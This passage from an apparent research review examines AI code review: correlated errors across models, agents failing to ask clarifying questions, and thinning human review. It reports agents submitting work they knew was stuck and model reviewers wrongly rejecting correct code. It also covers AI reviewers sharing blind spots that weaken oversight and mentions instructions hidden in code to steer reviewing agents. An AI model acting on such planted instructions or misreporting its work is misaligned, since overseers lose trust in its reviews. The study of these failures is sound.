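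As a rough estimate from the 5% figure, a team that has run Luna nine times can expect one run of another model to catch about one in twenty of the listed bugs that Luna missed.

### What another review adds

Pooling several runs of one model helps, though much less than the individual catch rates suggest. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, caught 15.9% of the listed bugs per run on average. If five runs missed bugs independently, together they would catch

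$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^5 = 57.9\%$$

They actually caught 26.7%. Lieret and colleagues found a similar shortfall on five large repositories. Luna repaired 1.6% of the bugs in one run and 4.1% in ten separate runs combined, but the ten runs would have repaired about 15% if their results had been statistically independent.

Pooling the five Muse Spark runs raised the catch rate to 1.7 times that of one run, but it also roughly doubled the number of distinct reports to read, to 15,233. A team can instead keep only the reports that recur across runs. The bugs that Luna reported in all ten of its runs matched the maintainers' list 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for a single run. The ten runs cost about $150, and comparing their reports to find duplicates cost another $1,007.

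Repeating the search indefinitely would eventually make things worse. Paina and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the repeated runs, and it predicts that new reports never stop arriving. The code contains only a limited number $U$ of bugs that maintainers would want to fix, so among $K$ distinct reports

$$\text{share not worth fixing} \geq 1 - \frac{U}{K}$$

With 5,000 such bugs and 20,000 reports, at least three quarters of the reports would be useless. The prediction extrapolates from at most ten runs, but new reports were still arriving. Luna's last five runs raised its total from 5,689 to 7,472.

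Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. The test used 30 files written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Only ten of the files were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair would have found 64% if the two models had missed errors independently.

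Much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 files where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The 56.7% is also the highest result from several pairings of the same runs, and the lowest was 44.7%.

Mixing models also had a small advantage in a search for security flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten inexpensive models could find 95 known vulnerabilities when told which files to examine. Four runs of the best model found 65, while one run from each of the top four models would find 68 on average. This gap understates the benefit of variety, because three of those four models were weaker than the best one. When the models were also given a short security briefing, there were 11 vulnerabilities that none of them found.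 The researchers work for AISLE, a company whose AI system originally found all 95, so the collection contains no flaws that are beyond every AI system.

Changing the method may add as much as changing the model. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), agents looked for bugs by writing tests, either in a baseline mode or in a mode built around general properties that code should always satisfy. The best combination of model and mode reliably found some of the bugs, and the other combinations together added 46 more. Running the best combination's model in the other mode added 30 of these, and all the other models added the remaining 16. This split somewhat favors the change of mode, because it was counted first and got credit for any bugs that the other models also found.

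Using several reviews also requires combining them. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested this on 1,000 real pull requests, using a model to merge several reviews and discard the points it judged wrong. The largest gain in F1, a score that combines precision and catch rate, was 43.67%, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026).

### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

If better models also become more alike, a second AI reviewer will be worth less over time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this with multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

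$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 60% of five-option questions would agree by chance on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2/4 = 40\%$ of them. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

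Among 130 models, the more accurate ones resembled each other more, even when different companies had made them. Nine models judged written answers by 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

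Scalable oversight becomes less reliable if AI reviewers increasingly make the same mistakes as the models they check. As models improve, people find the models' mistakes harder to spot and rely more on AI reviewers, so the reviewers would approve the errors that people are also least able to catch.

The evidence is correlational, and one assumption behind $\kappa$ is doubtful. Some questions have one very tempting wrong option, which two independent models would both tend to choose. Strong models get most of the easy questions right, so questions like these could make up a larger share of their errors. However, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main explanation.

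*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and also found that more accurate ones made more correlated errors. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examined 18 models from six families and found that a model acting as a judge was more likely to approve another model's wrong answers when its errors depended more strongly on that model's. Giving less weight to judges with this dependence worked better than a simple majority vote.

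Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compared how well 38 models' replies to unrelated chat prompts compress together, which indicates shared patterns in the text. To account for tempting wrong options, they used other models to estimate how strongly each question attracts the same wrong answer. Pairs with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for having fewer shared patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning brought no such benefit once the researchers accounted for shared patterns.

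Code review is very different from answering multiple-choice questions, because a reviewer must first notice that something might be wrong. PROBE shows considerable overlap between models on real code, but it does not test whether the overlap grows as models improve. Its bugs also date from before 2025, when people still wrote most code. PROBE can't measure whether a reviewer overlooks the same cases as the agent that wrote the code, which matters most when reviewing a coding agent's work. Song's files did come from an AI model, and on the ten code files Claude's reviews of its own work scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. But the errors in those files were planted, so they may not resemble the ones Claude makes without noticing.

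## Experiments on wrong assumptions and misread intent

Checks can detect misread intent only with evidence of what the requester wanted, and wrong assumptions only with evidence of what is true of the system. An agent can help record the requester's intent by asking questions before it writes the code, or by having the requester confirm examples of what the code should do.

### Whether agents notice that information is missing

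One way to test Karpathy's complaint that agents don't ask for clarification is to remove information from a task. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each problem report as a summary without most of the details. It also played the user, using the original report to answer the agent's questions and naming the files to change if asked.

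In the first experiment, the agents had to ask questions, and the answers recovered much of the performance lost to the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many.

In the second experiment, each agent received either a full report or a summary and chose whether to ask questions. When the prompt said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the summaries. When the prompt said asking was critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions about 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, which performs about as well on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, never asked questions under any prompt. The summaries were vaguer than most poorly written reports from real users, so their gaps should have been easy to notice.

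Other gaps appear only once the work is under way. For Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, annotators planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them from SWE-Bench Pro and half of them database queries. One task, for example, required "appropriate" handling of part of a version number without saying what that was. A simulated colleague supplied the missing information only when a question targeted it. These are the results on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded:

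| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The agents' judgement was better than the sharp drop in solved tasks suggests, because they had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. A typical task had four gaps, so an agent that noticed each one with probability 0.8 would find them all only 41% of the time. Still, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

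According to an AI judge that classified the failures, the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Training can change this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, after which it asked better questions and solved more unseen tasks. Training on database queries alone also helped with the software tasks.

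### How far answers help current agents

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance platform Upwork. An AI model playing the client had the complete requirements. The agent could inspect the supplied files and ask the client any number of questions, but then had to write the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing all the hidden tests on 67% of the tasks. It may have had an advantage because it also helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions.

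Li and colleagues gave two smaller models three different amounts of information:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The agents missed more requirements by failing to ask than by misunderstanding the answers. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully revealed only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents later described only 3–6% of the fully revealed requirements wrongly, and some others incompletely.

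An agent can also explain a requirement correctly and still implement it wrongly. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should raise an error and that a valid empty history should not. But its code began by converting the input to a list, and in Python `list({})` gives `[]`, so an invalid empty dictionary became a valid empty list. Each of the nine models correctly explained but wrongly implemented 6–8% of the requirements.

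When the two smaller models could keep asking questions while they coded, their success rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Exploring doesn't require writing any code, so this result doesn't show that agents should ask questions while coding. Both results are consistent with an approach in which the agent reads the existing material, then asks questions, and only then starts to write code.

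Missing rules are especially hard to notice, because an agent can finish the job without them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report. Removing the goal reduced the share of runs that completed the task from 77% to 14%. When the constraints were missing, such as which data the agent must not open, 77.5% of runs still completed the task, but all of those runs broke the original rules.

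An agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it, so that result is partly a consequence of the design. The more revealing result is that the agents rarely asked questions. Nobody answered their questions in this experiment, but Huang and colleagues used the same agent's results on the complete task to estimate the effect of full answers. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the constraints were missing.

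The user is often the wrong person to ask about facts of the system, because the answers are in the code or the data. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents establish before coding with a list of what they need to know. The three agents it covers were most reliable on the intent and scope of a request. Codex covered only 42% of the points about code structure and 42% of those about the meaning of data, and Claude Code's weakest area was code structure, at 54%. The error in `latest_order` also involves a fact that an agent could have looked up, namely whether the orders arrive sorted by date.

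### The burden on the user

On the software tasks in Trinh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 asked the simulated colleague nearly four questions for each one that targeted a planted gap. Some of the other questions may have been sensible, but a real colleague would still have had to answer them.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to get the same benefit from fewer questions. Removing information from SWE-bench Verified reports cut one agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Removing error messages and similar details seemed to matter most, and removing the expected behaviour less, but the sample was too small to be sure of the order. The order may also apply only to bug reports, since a request for a new feature has no error message.

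They then trained a small model to ask for useful information that the user was likely to know. For example, a user can usually copy out an error message but can't describe the internal state of a cache. The agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with this model's questions, about as many as with GPT-5's, but the user answered an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

An AI system played the user in every experiment that gave the agent answers. A simulated user is always available and doesn't lose patience, so these experiments measure how much answers help the agent but not how much interruptions burden a person.

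### Specifications that the user confirms

A tool can show the user what the code would do and ask whether that is right, instead of asking an open question. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues for turning requests into tests or formal conditions that a computer can check. The difficulty, Lahiri acknowledges, is that only the user can say whether such a specification is correct.

TiCoder, a tool described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), has a language model write several versions of a function and several tests. It runs every test on every version and shows the user the test that divides the versions most evenly. If $n_+$ versions pass a test and $n_-$ fail it, the test's score is

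$$s = \frac{\min(n_+, n_-)}{\max(n_+, n_-)}$$

The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the versions that contradict the answer. Suppose that three of five versions of `sale_price` subtract 20 and the other two subtract 20 per cent:

```python
assert sale_price(100) == 80    # all five pass, score 0
assert sale_price(50) == 30     # three pass and two fail, score 2/3
```

TiCoder shows the shop the second test, the shop rejects it, and TiCoder discards the three wrong versions. But if all five versions subtract 20, both tests score zero, so the second no longer ranks higher. If TiCoder shows the first test instead, the shop will approve it, because 80 is the right price under either reading. All five wrong versions will then have passed a test the shop approved.

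The model might instead propose a general rule, `sale_price(p) == p - 20`. The error is now in the specification, so code that subtracts 20 satisfies the rule. A shopkeeper who reads the rule may notice the mistake or may see only the familiar 20. An example with a price of 15 would make the mistake much harder to miss, because the sale price would be −5.

In one experiment, 15 people used TiCoder and an ordinary assistant to judge AI-written Python functions. Lahiri reports that with TiCoder the share of correct judgements rose from 40% to 84% and the work took less mental effort. However, the researchers chose tasks for which the tests would eliminate at least one wrong version. Participants also judged the code against a description they were given, such as finding the smallest missing number in a sorted list, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice a misreading of their own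 vaguer intentions.

In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder found a test that matched the user's intent after an average of only 1.7 queries on one set of short problems and 1.5 on another. These averages must exclude failures, because 13% of problems in the first set still had no such test after ten queries.

General conditions cover more inputs than single examples do, but people find it harder to see what they leave out. Lahiri discusses a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The original is in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct. In Python it would be roughly this:

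```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

The first line requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the second forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it doesn't require the common elements to appear in the result, so a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A developer could therefore prove that a useless function meets the specification.

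An automated check found the gap in the specification by altering a correct output and testing whether the specification rejected the altered version. For the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, the correct result is `[2, 3]`, but the specification also accepts `[2]`. The user still has to supply or confirm some correct outputs for this method to start from.

### Reviewers that misread the requirements

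A written requirement helps only if the reviewer reads it correctly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one defective program. The models had to say whether the code met the description without running anything. The first prompt asked for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both plus a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected in HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

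| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

The more demanding prompts did make some models stricter with defective code. On another set of tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 defective programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and almost none when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

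The study sorted the reasons given for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% the model claimed there was a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it, and in 13% it claimed there was a mistake at a boundary. In 14% it added a requirement that was not in the description, and in 12% it misread the description, so in about a quarter of cases it misread the requester's intent. Some of these may have been reasonable disagreements, because a short description can allow several readings and the benchmark's solution follows only one.

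Reviewers can avoid wrongly rejecting this much work. Guo and colleagues' small reviewer models also rejected a lot of good work, but the current Claude models that reviewed Django patches with tools rejected few correct ones.

The researchers also used the proposed fixes to check the rejections. They ran the original program and the model's fix on the same tests, and overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16%, while most models accepted slightly more defective programs. The tests included the benchmark's own, which a real project wouldn't have for a new change. Without them, a proposed fix could still give the user a concrete choice. If a reviewer rejects `sale_price` and offers a version that subtracts 20 per cent, the shop can compare the two results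 for a price of 50 and choose one.

### Auditing inferred assumptions

Where nobody has written down the assumptions behind some code, a reviewer can try to reconstruct them. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, do this for security flaws with a method called CREED. A single prompt has a language model take one function through five steps:

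1. Identify what the code does, from individual operations up to the purpose of the whole function.
2. Infer what the developer must have believed when writing each part.
3. Judge whether each belief is reasonable by the standards of ordinary security practice.
4. Work out the conditions under which the belief would be false.
5. Report a possible vulnerability if the belief is unreasonable or if those conditions could arise.

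One of their examples is a sign-in function, simplified here and translated into Python:

```python
def sign_in(email, password):
    user = find_user(email)
    if user is None:
        return "invalid credentials"
    if user.password == hash_password(password, user.salt):
        return start_session(user)
    return "invalid credentials"
```

The function returns the same message for an unknown email address as for a wrong password. From this, CREED inferred that the developer believed an attacker could not tell the two apart, which is a reasonable aim. But the function computes a hash only when the user exists, so it replies more slowly for existing users, and an attacker can time the replies to find out who has an account. In another example, a function let a user cancel a payment after checking only that the payment belonged to the same website. CREED judged the belief behind this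 check to be itself unreasonable, because belonging to a site doesn't entitle someone to cancel another person's payment.

Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 functions with recently disclosed vulnerabilities, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It explained 39 of them correctly, while the same model with a general security prompt and extra time to reason explained 34. With only 50 functions, chance could account for that difference. CREED found 15 of the 21 vulnerabilities that Liu and Böhme judged impossible to express as a general pattern for static analysis, compared with 12 for the general prompt. Removing any one of the steps they tested lowered CREED's total. Removing the first step lowered it the most, to 30.

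CREED produced 7.9 findings for someone to read for each known vulnerability it explained, compared with 11.3 for the general prompt. Many of the extra findings were also real. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function and judged 37 of the 50 correct, including 14 that identified vulnerabilities other than the expected one. But every function tested was known to be vulnerable, so a larger share of the findings would probably be false in ordinary code.

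Ten of the 13 false first findings came from looking at one function at a time. In each, CREED described a real danger that the function's calling code, or another function it called, already prevented. The same problem would arise with `latest_order`, because only its calling code can show whether the list is sorted.

CREED also relies on general security practice to decide which beliefs are reasonable, but that practice doesn't cover many requirements. For example, CREED missed a flaw that let users of a file-sharing program share files they had no permission to download. The function checked only for permission to share, which looks sensible unless the auditor knows that this application also requires permission to download.

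## Code review in working projects since coding agents arrived

Researchers who test AI reviewers know which changes are wrong, but nobody knows this for a working project. The project's history shows who reviewed each pull request, what they wrote, and whether it was merged and later reverted. This can show how reviewing has changed since coding agents arrived, but it gives only indirect evidence of what reviewers miss, because defects that nobody has noticed aren't recorded.

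*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on more than 120,000 repositories, that 22–29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Rejected pull requests seem an obvious place to count the defects that review catches. Three studies have looked at why projects reject agents' work, all using the same collection of 932,791 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the collection, which covers five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It ends on 1 August 2025, several months before the improvement that Karpathy noticed.

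*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) looks for the main reason behind each of 600 rejections. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares 545 rejected pull requests by agents with 109 by people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 353 rejected pull requests and 364 merged ones, all with at least one comment from a person. The table covers only the agents' rejected pull requests.

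| Study | Number | Rejected for faulty code | No visible reason or no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | 38% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 1% | 69% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 33% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Nakashima and colleagues took the reason for each rejection from the review discussion, so they recorded no reason for a pull request that failed the project's tests and was then closed without comment. The other two studies also count failed automatic checks. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, failed checks account for 99 of the 133 rejections for faulty code. The other 34, less than 6% of the sample, were 19 incorrect and 15 incomplete implementations. Peralta and colleagues probably found a higher share of faulty code partly because they excluded pull requests that no person commented on.

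Reviewers who did give a reason rarely mentioned a defect. Nakashima and colleagues found that a bug or broken interface was the stated reason for rejecting six of the 545 agent pull requests and one of the 109 human ones. More often, someone had already made the change another way, or the pull request had gone inactive. Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, which probably explains why inactivity accounts for 32% of its rejections. Some pull requests were only experiments to see what an agent would do. People's rejected pull requests also often received no feedback (62%, compared with 67.9% for agents and people combined).

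Rejections also leave out many of the defects that reviewers catch. If a reviewer points out a missing case and the agent adds it, the project merges the pull request. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 28 were merged after the agent responded to feedback and another 28 after a reviewer changed the code directly. Most of this help concerned things like missing tests and project conventions rather than the main function of the code. Another 288 (79.1%) had no visible feedback or correction. The record doesn't show whether reviewers read those changes carefully and found nothing wrong or approved them without reading them.

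Calculating a project's catch rate requires knowing how many defective changes it merged, so even a perfect count of the defects behind rejections is not enough. Suppose a project rejects 60 of 1,000 pull requests because of defects. If it merged another 40 defective pull requests, it caught 60% of the defective ones, but if it merged another 240, it caught only 20%.

In Ehsani and colleagues' analysis of 33,596 pull requests, each additional failed automatic check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, while the number of review comments had no clear relationship with the outcome. Automatic checks evidently account for much of the visible filtering of pull requests, and they are also the checks that agents can most easily satisfy before submitting.

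### Output has grown faster than human review

The most detailed record of what happens to review comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and the firm paid for AI tools without limits on use. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

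Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 number, while human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. Automated review covered much of the resulting gap in review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Because the total had tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a commented human review still rose by roughly two thirds. But the number with no human review grew about ninefold, to roughly the total number of pull requests at the company in early 2025.

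When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, they found that reviewers did not go easier on AI-authored work. The AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the merge. Human review became thinner across the company because of the volume of work and a growing reliance on AI review and automatic approval.

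Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of completed work items did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review, which took longer, involved more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that much of the gain in writing code disappears before release, because human work later in the process slows delivery.

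In the average firm that adopted agents, reviewers wrote more and asked for more changes, while at the company He and colleagues studied, a shrinking share of pull requests got a comment. That company had a public target for merged pull requests, which gave it a strong reason to keep review from becoming the bottleneck. Neither result shows how many defects reviewers caught. More requests for changes could mean agents write worse code or reviewers look harder. The requests could also be mostly about maintenance, as were three quarters of the findings in the reviews Mäntylä and Lassenius studied.

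Open-source projects show a smaller decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. From early 2024 to mid-2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors accounted for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also declined, but this could happen even if reviewers were just as attentive, because they may have less to say about each line of a longer change.

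*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) follows 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so the before-and-after change alone is not evidence that agents make reviewers complacent. Pull request descriptions and testing did change more where agents were present, with descriptions growing 76.8% longer and testing improving slightly.

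The comparison rules out a large effect specific to repositories with agents. It is weaker evidence that AI plays no part in the wider trend, because people can submit AI-written code under their own names to repositories that show no agent activity. The data come from the AIDev collection, so they mostly describe how developers reacted to older agents.

### Reverts, later fixes and surviving warnings

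If thinner review lets more defects through, people should eventually notice some of them, and may then revert (undo) or repair the change. At He and colleagues' company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level because developers were opening 1.8 times as many pull requests. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than total output, to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

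The researchers also found that in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. That is a short time to find a subtle defect. In the PROBE projects, maintainers were still fixing bugs from the January 2025 code 18 months later. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they don't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

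Developers also rarely revert agents' work in open source. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), they reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than they reverted commits by people. For each bug fix made by a person, the study also checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. If agents' commits cause bugs as often as other commits, an agent that made 30% of a project's commits might be expected to have made the commit before 30% of these fixes. Claude Code's share was about a third of the expected share, which would be 10% in this example. The shares for OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56 times the expected share.

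This is some evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with bugs, but the measure is biased in agents' favour. It counts only fixes by people, and a developer who has an agent write a file may well have the agent repair it too. More than half of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing bugs in their messages. Also, the previous commit to a file often isn't the one that introduced the bug.

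Revert rates would also be low if agents' errors had become subtler. Developers notice a broken build within minutes, but a missing case surfaces only when someone supplies the right input, and a shop may not notice a wrongly calculated discount until it does its accounts. If an agent stopped making conspicuous errors and kept making all the others, its revert rate would fall while the number of hidden defects stayed the same. Reverts aren't labelled by the class of defect that led to them, so researchers can't distinguish this from a general improvement using the totals.

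*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks different classes of problem over time. The researchers ran static analysers on the code before and after each AI-authored commit in more than 6,000 repositories, then checked whether each new problem was still there in the latest version. They separated correctness problems, security problems and code smells, which are signs of poor structure. The method can show how long developers leave a known type of warning in place, but like any count of analysers' warnings, it leaves out misread requests and most missing features. A warning's survival is also ambiguous, since developers may leave it alone because it is harmless, and a warning may disappear only because someone deleted the code around it.

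### Experiments with human reviewers

People have not done well at judging code in experiments with known defects. Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' experiment found fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT. In the TiCoder experiment, participants with an ordinary assistant judged fewer than half of the functions correctly. People also disagree about what is acceptable. Maintainers who judged benchmark patches rejected some human-written changes their projects had already merged.

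Knowing that AI wrote the code seems to make people more careful. Li, Zhang and Hassan cite research with eye tracking and instrumented code editors in which developers searched and checked more when they knew a snippet was AI-generated. The developers found the work more mentally demanding but did better on some tasks. This is consistent with the extra comments that AI-authored pull requests received at the company studied by He and colleagues. Extra care takes time, though, and each reviewer at that company had about twice as many pull requests as before.

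Poor review would matter less if the code were easy to correct later. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, developers extended code that others had written with AI help and found it no harder to maintain than code written without it. The experiment tested how easily people can change the code, so it gives little evidence about defects they haven't noticed.

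### How common AI review of AI-written code is

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for software engineers. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in findings such as the 45% who named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

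In the same survey, 82% said that developers at their organisations still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Many of those reviews could be quick approvals, because 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, and reviewers need that context to catch a wrong assumption about another component.

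About three quarters of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not the defects the tool misses. An agent that misread "take 20 off" as a fixed amount when writing the code may misread it the same way when reviewing, and so not flag the error for a person to verify.

Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects. The rest may know how quickly they merge code, but they cannot directly tell whether a change in how they review it has let more defects through.

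### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that projects should stop requiring human review for most changes. The paper has no new data but cites earlier studies in which human reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and rarely found deep logic errors. Monperrus argues that an agent can read the whole repository, run the tests and write a fix as well as a comment. Agents can also meet the other goals of review, such as enforcing style and explaining changes to the team, more cheaply than people can.

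Monperrus thinks that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. People approve agents' code because it reads well and passes the tests, and agents produce too much of it for people to read properly. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change. People would step in when the agent is uncertain, when the risk is high, or when the change involves new architecture or code for which a named person is legally responsible.

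The evidence supports the point about volume. Output outgrew the supply of reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied, and review became a bottleneck across the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied. The evidence only partly supports the claim that human review turns into a formality. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled at He and colleagues' company, but AI-authored changes there drew more comments than other changes, and reviewers in Chen and Stratton's firms asked for more revisions after agents arrived.

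The company in He and colleagues' study also came close to testing Monperrus's proposal, since it moved much of its reviewing to AI and saw no jump in the share of changes reverted. This is only weak evidence for the proposal, because missing cases and misread intent are the defects least likely to cause a quick revert.

Monperrus is less convincing in arguing that agents find the same problems people do. The argument rests partly on agents solving more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but passing those tests is weak evidence that an agent can judge whether somebody else's change is right, and some of the patches that pass are wrong. When Yang and colleagues tested reviewing directly, people and Claude Opus 5 each found bugs that the other had missed. That is a reason to use both where a missed defect would be serious, but not to have a person review every routine change.

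Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may silently approve a defect, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree before a merge. That will help less than it seems to if the agents share blind spots, as the models that searched the PROBE projects did. Someone can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, a danger human reviewers don't face, and Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this.

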